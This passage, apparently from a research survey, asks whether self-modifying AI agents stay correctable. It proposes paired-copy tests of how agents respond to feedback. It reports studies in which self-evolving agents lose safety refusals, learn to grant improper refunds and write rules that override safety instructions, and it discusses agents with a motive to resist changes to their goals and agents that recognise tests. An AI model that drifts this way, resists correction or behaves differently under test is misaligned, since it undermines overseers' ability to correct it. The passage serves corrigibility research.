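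If all four are true, the system will respond to the new correction only by luck. Suppose an agent has an instruction to read a file of user comments before each task. The agent then improves itself on a benchmark in which the file is always empty, so reading it wastes a step. Deleting the instruction raises the score slightly, so selection keeps that edit. When a user later writes a correction in the file, the agent doesn't read it.

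### How strict is selection?

Selection is often less precise than the argument assumes. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) measured how much a system's scores vary when the system hasn't changed. In three runs of a system that revises its own memory, 33 of the 60 accepted changes altered the score by less than two standard deviations of this random variation, so more than half may have made no real difference.

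Weak selection is less likely to remove an unused ability because of a slight drawback, but it also doesn't protect the ability. In the comments file example, the deletion might survive selection even if reading the file had no drawback, because the loss would not affect performance on any task. Doubts about the first premise therefore do little to weaken the conclusion.

Some systems keep old versions, which limits the damage if a newer version stops responding to correction. The Darwin Gödel Machine maintains an archive of agents instead of improving a single one, so an earlier agent that still responds to it might remain available.

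### Have the systems met such corrections before?

*Reglos* (2026) describes an assistant for which the second premise currently seems true. A coding agent proposes changes to the program that decides which memories the assistant sees, and a fixed evaluator scores them. So far, this outer loop has learned only from failures on benchmarks. The developers plan to let it learn from users by treating each memory that a user corrects or deletes as a failure to fix. Responding to those corrections would then improve the score.

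*AMemGym* (2026) shows that feedback can guide this kind of self-improvement. Its agents revised the prompt that governs what they remember, and those that received feedback on their memory scored higher than agents with a fixed prompt. But the feedback consisted of benchmark questions and answers, not objections from users.

Pretraining on text gives a broader reason to doubt the second premise. The text contains many kinds of written corrections, so a new one may not be a new kind of signal. An agent that edits only its notes or code keeps the underlying model's ability to understand written corrections, which a self-referential network trained only on labels or rewards lacks.

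An agent that understands a correction now may still not use it in later tasks, because it may store only a short summary of it. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use what they store by altering either the raw records of past attempts or the short lessons drawn from them. Removing or replacing the raw records clearly lowered performance on most tasks. Replacing the lessons with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols usually made little difference, even for agents that had no raw records. On some knowledge tests, though, raw records and lessons mattered about equally.

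Removing the lessons altogether did lower performance in the agents that had only lessons, so part of their benefit may have come from having any text there, whatever it said. A user's correction could likewise lose its effect once an agent has shortened it to a one-line lesson. The lessons in this experiment were about how to do tasks, so corrections from users would need a separate test.

### Could varied tasks keep a system responsive?

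A system can respond to corrections it never practiced if its training tasks varied enough to favor a general rule, as they did for DiscoRL and for the memory-based networks trained on thousands of random tasks. But variety helps only with the features that varied, which is why the simulated walker trained on many bodies but one reward failed to follow some new rewards. A coding agent could improve itself on thousands of programming problems, all scored by automatic tests, and still get no practice in handling a person's objection.

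A language model with frozen weights also stays somewhat responsive to correction, but systems such as SEAL change the weights. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits one after another, the model gradually got worse at answering questions about earlier passages. Their outer loop did not reward the model for retaining old knowledge. A correction stored in the weights could fade in the same way. The experiment didn't measure whether the model also got worse at learning from new passages.

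### What remains outside the system's control

The fourth premise is the weakest for current systems, because each of them leaves something important for people to change.

| System | What it changes | What stays outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Self-referential weights | All the weights in a layer | The starting weights and the form of the update |
| HOPE | Its fast memories, learning rates and forgetting rates | The starting states and the form of the updates |
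| SEAL | Its training data and settings | The fine-tuning procedure and the reward |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | The archive and the choice of which agents to modify next |
| Reglos | The program that selects memories | The evaluator |

Developers can also retrain the model, delete a memory or restore an earlier version. None of these steps requires the agent's learned update rule to respond to the correction. In the comments file example, a developer who noticed that the instruction was missing could put it back.

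Users often have no such access. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) studies agents whose users can send requests and feedback but can't edit the agent's instructions, memory or tools. The fourth premise is true for those users. Developers have to notice the problem before they can fix it, and a system that keeps learning from the same tasks may undo the fix, much as the walking robot's Hebbian rule restored its deleted weights.

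### Does safety training survive self-improvement?

Most of the evidence about how self-improving agents change comes from safety research. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured agents before and after they updated their memory, workflow or weights, then tried a simple fix for each. For memory, they told the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules. For the workflow, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety, and for the weights, they gave the model further safety training. The table gives percentages.

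| What the agent changed | Measure | Before | After | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Refuses harmful requests | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory of customer cases | Acts against users' or others' interests | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Workflow for coding | Refuses harmful requests | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Weights, through self-training | Responds safely | above 62.75 | 59.5 | 62.75 |

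The written instructions recovered about a quarter of the lost safety, so the agents still responded to correction, but less than needed. A single sentence may have been a weak correction. The researchers would have to give the same correction to agents that behaved just as badly for some other reason to find out whether self-improvement had made the agents less responsive. The main experiments don't include this comparison, which also limits what the result for retraining from outside can show.

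In one simulation, a customer service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety had fallen sharply. The agent was highly responsive to feedback, but the feedback rewarded the wrong behavior.

Harmless experience can also make agents less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues let seven models build up memories from harmless tasks alone, and all seven then carried out more harmful requests. On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37 percent of harmful requests without the memories and 51 percent with them. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o carried out 38 percent, so a longer prompt was not the cause. The memories mostly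 described how to complete tasks, which made the agents more inclined to act.

Adding examples of refusals to the memory limited this rise, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. This suggests that stored lessons can make agents more likely to behave as the lessons describe, at least when choosing between acting and refusing. However, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added the refusals while the memory was forming, so an agent that had already drifted might respond differently.

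Das and colleagues gave the same personal-assistant tasks to agents that could modify themselves and agents that could not. Their main result is that the self-modifying agents had 316 safety failures in 720 tests and the others had none. But their method searched for tasks on which only the self-modifying agent failed, so these numbers exaggerate the difference. Across all tasks the search tried, the self-modifying agents failed 1,105 times in 3,435 attempts (32 percent) and the others 833 times (24 percent). The agents received feedback on whether they had completed a task but never on whether they had done so safely, so the benchmark measures drift, not the response to correction.

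In some of these failures, agents had written themselves general rules, with words such as "always", and these rules took priority over the original safety instructions. Such rules might also override a later correction.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that had been trained to solve problems with a coding tool. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2 points, minus 0.7 if the model used the tool or 0.2 if it didn't, for a total of 0.5 with the tool and 1.0 without it. With no easy problems in its context, the model used the tool on 57 percent of hard problems and solved 59 percent of the hard problems overall. After five easy problems, it used the tool on 17 percent and solved 45 percent.

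Recent experience had influenced the model more than its earlier training, although no weights had changed. Han and colleagues interpret this as a response to reward. But they did not give the model the same record with different rewards, so the model may partly have been repeating its earlier choices, as language models tend to do.

### Inability and motive

An agent that never reads the comments file can't use a correction. Another agent might understand the correction and have a reason to avoid it. The four premises concern the inability to use a correction, and they don't require the system to want anything.

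The usual argument that a system would have a motive to resist correction begins with an agent that has a utility function, a formula that scores possible futures. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes changes to how the agent will choose its actions from changes to its utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not choose to change its utility function if it judges the change by its current one.

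Suppose an agent's utility is the number of trees it plants. It expects to plant 100 trees if it keeps this utility function and 10 if the function changes to count flowers. It judges both outcomes by its current function, so it prefers to keep that function, however many flowers it would grow after the change. This also gives it a reason to prefer that nobody else changes the function. The agent has these preferences only because it can predict what the correction would do.

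It is uncertain whether learned systems have goals of this kind. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that training can produce a network that pursues its own objective, which may differ from the training objective. Irie and colleagues cite it when they warn that there is "no guarantee" that their network's self-modifications will preserve its original objective. An agent with a new objective would have a motive to avoid correction only if it could foresee that the correction would change its objective. The experiments on safety drift don't show this, because habits learned from past rewards and examples are enough to explain the refunds, the unused tool and the lost refusals.

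A system that can't use a correction should need a different remedy from one that has a motive to resist it. If the form of the correction is the problem, putting it into a familiar form should help, and so should training on more kinds of feedback. Neither remedy would remove a motive to resist. An agent with such a motive might follow a written comment about a spelling mistake but not one about changing its goal, even though both comments have the same form.

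*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to remove an agent's motive to resist updates by altering its goal. In a small simulated grid world, agents with the altered goal came closest to the intended behavior when someone updated their goal, although large rewards for accepting updates worked about as well. An agent with such a goal would still need a working way to receive the update.

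## How could one test whether a learning system still responds to new kinds of feedback?

Developers can test directly for a loss of responsiveness by making two copies of a learner at the same moment, giving both the same experience with opposite feedback, and measuring how much their behavior then differs. Nobody seems to have run this test in full on a meta-learned update rule, but published experiments have used many of its parts, including identical copies, reversed rewards and repeated checks during self-modification. The response ratio, the held-out kinds of signal and the diagnostic table described here are untested proposals.

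### The paired-copy test

The test has four steps.

1. Copy everything that affects learning, including the weights, the memory, the update rule and any running averages it keeps.
2. Show both copies the same situations and actions, but give them opposite feedback.
3. Stop all learning and measure both copies on the same new situations.
4. Repeat the first three steps with a hand-written update rule from the same starting point.

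Let $b$ be a measure of behavior that one kind of feedback (+) should raise and the opposite kind (−) should lower. The response ratio is

$$R = \frac{b^{+}_{\text{learned}} - b^{-}_{\text{learned}}}{b^{+}_{\text{hand}} - b^{-}_{\text{hand}}}$$

The single-weight problem from the start shows how it works. The weight $w$ begins at 0, the target is +1 for one copy and −1 for the other, and each rule runs for three steps. The reference is gradient descent with a step size of 1/5, which reaches either target in one step.

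| Rule | $w$, target +1 | $w$, target −1 | Difference | Response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a fifth of the gradient (reference) | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Go to +1 and stay there | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move 0.1 against the gradient | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Move 0.1 along the gradient | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Subtract half the gradient | 4.375 | −4.375 | 8.75 | 4.375 |

A ratio of 0 means the feedback had no effect, 1 means it had as much effect as under the reference rule, and a negative ratio means the learner moved the wrong way. A ratio above 1 isn't necessarily good. The rule that subtracts half the gradient gets 4.375 because it overshoots, so a tester should report performance next to the ratio. The consistency score of Xiong and colleagues also divides by the result of ordinary training, but it measures performance on one goal at a time, and an agent that already behaves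 suitably can score well without using the feedback.

A single ratio doesn't show whether a learner responds equally in both directions. A learner that moves to 1 when the target is +1 and stays at 0 when the target is −1 scores 0.5, the same as one that moves halfway to each target. Adding a third copy that receives no feedback would distinguish the two.

Two copies can also behave differently by chance, since many learners choose their actions partly at random. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) therefore compares repeated runs, never single replies. The tester should also run pairs in which both copies get the same feedback. The average difference within these pairs should be close to zero, and the spread of the differences shows how large a real effect has to be to stand out from chance.

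The right reference depends on the learner. A memory-based agent could be compared with the same network trained with policy gradients, and the learner that predicts coin tosses with a frequency counter. There is no obvious hand-written algorithm to compare with a language model that learns from a conversation, so a tester could fine-tune a copy of the model on the same corrections or give people the same task. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* gave people and models the same reversal task, online for people and as text for models.

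### The closest published experiment

In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on a game in which the player answers A or B twice. In the better controlled of two experiments, both copies trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards. One copy received rewards only after the sequence "B, then A", while the other received them on plays chosen without regard to the answers.

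After 64 updates, both twins learned a new task with three steps and different answer options. The twin whose rewards had followed its answers learned faster in all 16 pairs. Over the first eight updates, its probability of giving the correct sequence rose an average of 8.67 percentage points more than its twin's.

This experiment measured how earlier feedback affects later learning, and a hand-written optimizer made all the updates, so it doesn't show whether a learned rule responds to feedback. It does show that a paired-copy test has to control what each copy practices. In the other experiment, each twin chose its own answers, and the twins soon practiced different things. The copies with meaningful rewards answered "B, then A" in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, compared with 634 for their twins. Schulz then trained more copies on the answers from the copies with meaningful rewards, but without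 the individual rewards. These new copies gained 3.35 points more on the new task than copies with no reward training, while the copies with meaningful rewards gained 3.81 points more. Much of the apparent effect of reward could have come from practicing those answers.

Schulz also subtracted each copy's starting performance. On two of four targets, the copies that learned faster had started behind their twins, so anyone judging by their initial answers would have picked the wrong copy as the better learner.

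Matching the actions can itself weaken learning. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on the experience of an identical agent that chose its own actions. The passive agents generally failed to learn from data that had been enough for the active one. Across 57 Atari games, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of situations on average. A weak response to recorded experience may therefore come from passivity. The tester should train the reference rule on the same record and also run a version in which every copy chooses its own actions.

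### Reversing the reward

Reversal is the simplest variation, and animal researchers have studied it for decades. An animal learns that one of two options brings food, and then the experimenter switches the food to the other option. Nilsson, Alsiö and colleagues point out in *The rat's not for turning* (2015) that an animal can fail this test in two ways. It may keep approaching the option that used to bring food (perseverance) or keep avoiding the option that used to bring none (learned non-reward).

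An experimenter can separate perseverance (sticking with the option that used to be rewarded) from learned non-reward (avoiding the option that used to go unrewarded) by replacing one option when the rewards switch. Suppose pressing the left lever used to be rewarded and pressing the right lever wasn't. If a new lever is now rewarded and the left one no longer is, errors suggest perseverance, because the animal has no history with the new lever. If the right lever is now rewarded and a new, unrewarded lever replaces the left one, errors suggest learned non-reward. Testers could do the same with software agents. Nilsson and colleagues warn against the common practice of counting early errors as perseverance and later ones as slow learning, because both old options are present throughout and can affect either phase.

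Whether the learner ever adopts the new rule also matters. *Feasibility of the Probabilistic Reversal Learning Task as an Outcome Measure* distinguishes perseverative errors, in which a person continues with the old choice, from regressive errors, in which the person switches to the new choice but then returns to the old one. A learner that makes regressive errors has responded to the feedback but doesn't retain the change.

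Ye's test of scheduling agents comes closest to applying the paired design to language models. Ye saved each session at one point and resumed it three times. In one branch the same group of tools kept working, in another an earlier group started working again, and in the third a group that had never worked became reliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 80 percent of its turns in the branch with no change and 74 percent after the return to the earlier group. Without the unchanged branch, all the failures after the return might have looked like rigidity, although the model failed almost as often when nothing had changed.

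Whether a model looks responsive also depends heavily on the choice of $b$. If $b$ is the share of calls to the earlier tool group, Ye's figures imply that Gemini's share was at least 44 percentage points higher when that group worked than when the other one still did. For GPT-5.5, they imply only that the difference was at least 4 points. But GPT-5.5 called several groups at once and completed every turn after the return, so it would look unresponsive if $b$ were the share of calls but not if $b$ were the share of completed turns.

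### Changing what an outcome is worth

A person can also correct a learner by changing the value of an outcome, without commenting on any action. Animal researchers call this outcome devaluation. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. One group spent two days on the final reward schedule, and the other spent seven. Before a test, each mouse had free access to one of the flavors for 45 minutes.

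Mice with two days of training pressed less when they had just had their fill of the flavor they worked for than when they had filled up on the other one. Mice with seven days of training pressed about equally in both cases. The researchers measured this with

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{presses}_{\text{devalued}}}{\text{presses}_{\text{devalued}} + \text{presses}_{\text{valued}}}$$

where 0.5 means that the change in value had no effect. A mouse that pressed 20 times for the devalued flavor and 60 times for the other would get 0.25. Other laboratories use different scales. The index in *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* subtracts devalued presses from valued ones before dividing by the total, which gives 0.5 for the same counts, and there 0 means no effect.

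The mice received no drinks during this test. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* explains that without rewards, an animal has to rely on what it already knows about its actions and their outcomes. After the test in that study, the researchers let their rats eat both foods freely to check that the devaluation had worked. A tester could similarly ask a language model which outcome is now worthless. If the model doesn't know, its behavior doesn't show whether it would have used the information.

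Manusky and colleagues also reversed the effect of pressing. A drink arrived every 20 seconds if the mouse did not press, and each press restarted the wait. The mice with longer training pressed more than the others and therefore received fewer drinks.

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation test for language-model agents. The experimenter would train one copy of an agent briefly and another at length, then make an outcome worthless, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agents it is worthless. The final test would give no feedback. Because a run of zero rewards is itself feedback to memory-based agents, the experimenter can restore their saved memory before each question as an extra precaution.

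Long training may not be enough to make a learner insensitive. In one experiment in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, people learned to avoid electric shocks to both wrists. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the participants, and tested whether they still responded to that wrist's warning signal. Schulz and Scheuber report that all five of the paper's attempts to produce habits through longer training failed.

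### Scale, delay, new goals and new channels

To test whether a learner responds to rewards on a new scale, the tester can give one copy of it a left lever with a reward of 50 and a right lever with a reward of 60, and swap the rewards for a second copy. Reversing the sign of the reward isn't enough, because a network that squashes large rewards can still respond differently to reward and punishment but may not separate 50 from 60. The tester can repeat this with much smaller rewards to find the range in which the learner responds.

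A tester needs a fresh pair of copies of the learner for each feedback scale, because training at a large scale could impair the same learner's later performance at a normal one. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) trained networks to produce random numbers with a large constant added, then gave them new numbers to learn. The larger the constant, the worse the networks learned the new numbers, even when these were centered on zero.

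A test of delay gives both copies their opposite rewards late, for instance by 10 or 100 steps, and changes nothing else. The reference must receive its rewards equally late, since delay makes any task harder. If a person would say which action a late comment refers to, the test should also link each late reward to its action.

Rewarding a goal that never earned reward in meta-training poses a different test from a reversal. One could take two copies of a simulated walker that has only been rewarded for moving forward, then reward one copy for crouching and the other for standing tall. Some of the recorded experience must include both postures, or the copies will have nothing to learn from.

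The last variation sends the feedback through a new channel, such as a written comment to an agent that has learned from scores. The most useful baseline is often the same learner's response to the familiar channel. For example, if opposite scores make two copies of the learner differ by 0.6 on some measure of behavior, and comments with the same content make another two copies differ by 0.15, the new channel has a quarter of the effect of the familiar one.

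### Holding out a kind of signal

Developers usually test generalization by leaving some tasks out of meta-training. DiscoRL learned games that were left out this way, but the kind of reward never changed. To test whether a rule can handle a new kind of feedback, developers would have to leave that kind out of meta-training entirely. For example, they could meta-train on scores, correct answers and demonstrations, then test on comparisons between two attempts. Repeating this with a different kind left out each time would show whether the result depends on the kind left out.

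A fair test needs feedback with a new meaning, delivered through an input that the rule has learned to use. An input that stayed at zero throughout meta-training has only arbitrary effects. One solution is a shared input whose meaning changes from task to task. A high value could mean success in one task and distance from the goal in another, and the held-out task would use a meaning that never came up in meta-training.

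The learner must also have some way to find out what the signal means. Without any evidence, not even a perfect learner could know whether a red light is praise or criticism. The tester can send the new signal together with a familiar reward for a while and then withdraw the reward. Suppose the signal reads 3 whenever the reward is 0 and 1 whenever the reward is 1. A hand-written reference can fit a straight line to these pairs,

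$$\text{reward} = \frac{3 - \text{signal}}{2}$$

and continue learning from the signal alone. In one copy the later signals favor the left lever, and in the other the right. A learner with a ratio near 1 has worked out the meaning and acted on it about as well as the reference.

Holding out a kind of signal from a language model is much harder, because its pretraining text describes so many kinds. Schulz and Scheuber propose two checks for a related problem in studies of "anxious" or "depressed" models. If an experiment uses text to change a model, researchers give the same text to other developers' models and ask them to predict the result. If the predictions are correct, the result may just continue a familiar pattern. If an experiment changes the weights, researchers give a description of the training to a copy of the model that hasn't had it. If this "told copy" shows the same change,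 the training may have added nothing that a description couldn't produce.

Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies of machines described in such terms or put into comparable states. None of the studies that used a model trained on text had ruled out this explanation with a test. Success with a familiar form of correction is weak evidence about an unfamiliar one, though this may not matter to a user who only wants the correction to work. Testers can reduce the problem by inventing a code and assigning its meanings at random for each trial, although the general idea of a code will still be familiar.

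### Repeating the test as a system changes itself

A self-modifying system needs repeated tests because a good result applies only to the version tested. Developers can save the system after each change, run the paired-copy test on the saved version, and then discard the copies so that the test doesn't also train the system.

Suppose the response ratio is 0.8 at the start, 0.75 after the system has modified itself ten times and 0.3 after twenty. Developers could check whether the modifications caused the drop by running a control system that does the same work without modifying itself. If the control still scored 0.8, they could test the versions between the tenth and twentieth modifications to find which modification was responsible.

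In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built EvoPathBench, a benchmark that does part of this. Its agents trade in simulated markets and store what they learn as memories or written skills, while the language model stays fixed. Each agent has five chances to update its stored knowledge, and the researchers test a frozen copy of the agent before the first update and after each update. In the reversal streams, the agent has three episodes under one market relationship, then two after that relationship has changed.

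The measure of adaptation after the second of these episodes is

$$\text{revision gain} = (Y_5 - Y_3) - (Y^{\text{fixed}}_5 - Y^{\text{fixed}}_3)$$

where $Y_3$ and $Y_5$ are the agent's scores on the changed task after three and five updates, and the scores marked "fixed" belong to an agent that stores nothing. The best of the nine methods, which draws a rule from each individual episode, had a gain of 0.716. Another method gained 0.666 after one episode of new evidence but only 0.284 after two. None of the gains was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. They conclude that no method revises outdated rules reliably. Each stream contains only one reversal, though, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent becomes less responsive as it accumulates changes.

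*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) also changes the rules in 18 environments without notice and checks whether agents update what is out of date while keeping what is still true. The agents kept much of the valid content but left some outdated content uncorrected.

For systems that change their weights, developers can add a general measure of how well the network still learns. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) gives a network arbitrary new targets and 2,000 steps to fit them. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the fraction of the starting loss $L_0$ that training removes in $T$ steps:

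$$P = \frac{L_0 - L_T}{L_0}$$

The targets are the network's own current outputs plus random offsets, so $L_0$ stays at about the same level however much the network has changed. If training lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.1, $P$ is 0.8. In experiments with simulated robots, plasticity fell most early in training, which suggests testing more often at the start. Because this measure uses ordinary training, it can detect a network that has become hard to correct from outside, but not a learned update rule that ignores feedback.

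Schulz predicted learning speed without further training, using a linear approximation built from each copy's weights. The predicted advantages on the four targets were 3.08 to 5.39 points, and the actual advantages were 3.27 to 5.39. The approximation works only for small weight changes, but it could reduce the computation needed for frequent checks.

### Finding out why a response is weak

If the ratio is low, a few further experiments can show which of the four mechanisms is at work. The tester can hold the signal constant to see whether the learner was using it, rescale it to a familiar range, supply a record that contains informative feedback, or retrain the learner from outside. The table gives the results to expect if only one mechanism is responsible.

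| Cause of the weak response | Hold the signal constant | Rescale the signal | Supply informative experience | Retrain from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No input for the signal | No change | No help | No help | Helps if the training method uses the signal |
| Task outside the set the rule can infer | Behavior changes | No help | Little help | Usually helps |
| Unfamiliar magnitude | Behavior may change | Helps | No help | Helps if the method handles the scale |
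| Poor exploration | No change | No help | Helps | Helps only once informative feedback arrives |

An agent that never finds a reward looks the same as one with no input for reward when the tester holds the reward signal constant. The tester can use the informative record to tell them apart. If none of the experiments helps, including outside retraining on informative data, the network itself may have become hard to train.

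Testers can also switch off stored knowledge. When Lin and colleagues withheld stored skills during a test, the score fell by 1.238 for one method, SkillBoost, but by only 0.005 for another, SkillGrad. A correction saved among SkillGrad's skills might therefore have little influence. Manusky and colleagues found that suppressing a brain region, the dorsolateral striatum, made mice with long training sensitive again to changes in the outcome. For artificial agents, Schulz and Scheuber suggest an equivalent step of silencing the internal pathway that links a cue directly to a response. This would work only if researchers can distinguish that pathway from the rest of the network.

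### What can make the result misleading

A short test can make slow learning look like a fixed limit. The single-weight rule that moves 0.1 at a time has a ratio of 0.3 after three steps, but it reaches the target after ten steps, and its ratio is then 1. The learner that allows only heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 does have a fixed limit. If one copy is given 90 heads in 100 tosses and the other is given 10, they predict 0.9 and 0.6, a difference of 0.3. The frequency counter's predictions differ by 0.78, so the ratio is 0.38. It is still 0.38 after 1,000 tosses in the same proportions.

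A single late measurement can also be misleading. Both groups in Schulz's first experiment had nearly reached the maximum after 16 updates, so a test only at the end would have missed the difference in speed. Schulz measured after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 updates, and *AdaExploreBench* also measures performance throughout the agent's exploration. For a rule such as VeLO, whose results depend on the declared length of the run, the tester should try several lengths.

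A weak reference can make an unresponsive learner look responsive. If opposite feedback separates two copies by 0.1 under both the learned rule and a badly tuned hand-written one, the ratio is 1. The tester should use several references and decide beforehand how large their response must be for the ratio to count. Rezk and colleagues criticize VeLO's original evaluation on the MLCommons tasks for comparing it only with Adam, although different optimizers perform best on different tasks. For memory-based agents, Xiong and colleagues recommend comparing against a strong current agent whose weights keep training on the new task.

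Some systems may behave differently if they recognize a test. Ye searched the agents' written reasoning for explicit references to a benchmark, test or experiment and found none in 35,095 passages from DeepSeek V4 Pro and 37 in 44,240 from MiMo-V2.5. But a model could notice a test without writing about it. The paired design doesn't remove this problem, because both copies may recognize the test and follow feedback that they would ignore in ordinary use. Developers can place some paired tests inside routine work and compare the results with how the system behaved after real corrections.

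The most serious risk is using the response ratio as a training target. A learner that obeyed every signal would score well on every variation, and anyone who could send it a message would control it. The tests therefore need pairs in which the learner should do nothing, such as random rewards, false claims that it can check, and instructions from someone with no authority over it. A system with ratios of 0.9 for valid corrections and 0.8 for invalid ones is worse at telling them apart than a system with 0.7 and 0.1. Somebody still has to decide which corrections are valid, and the learner needs evidence that a new kind of signal is valid.
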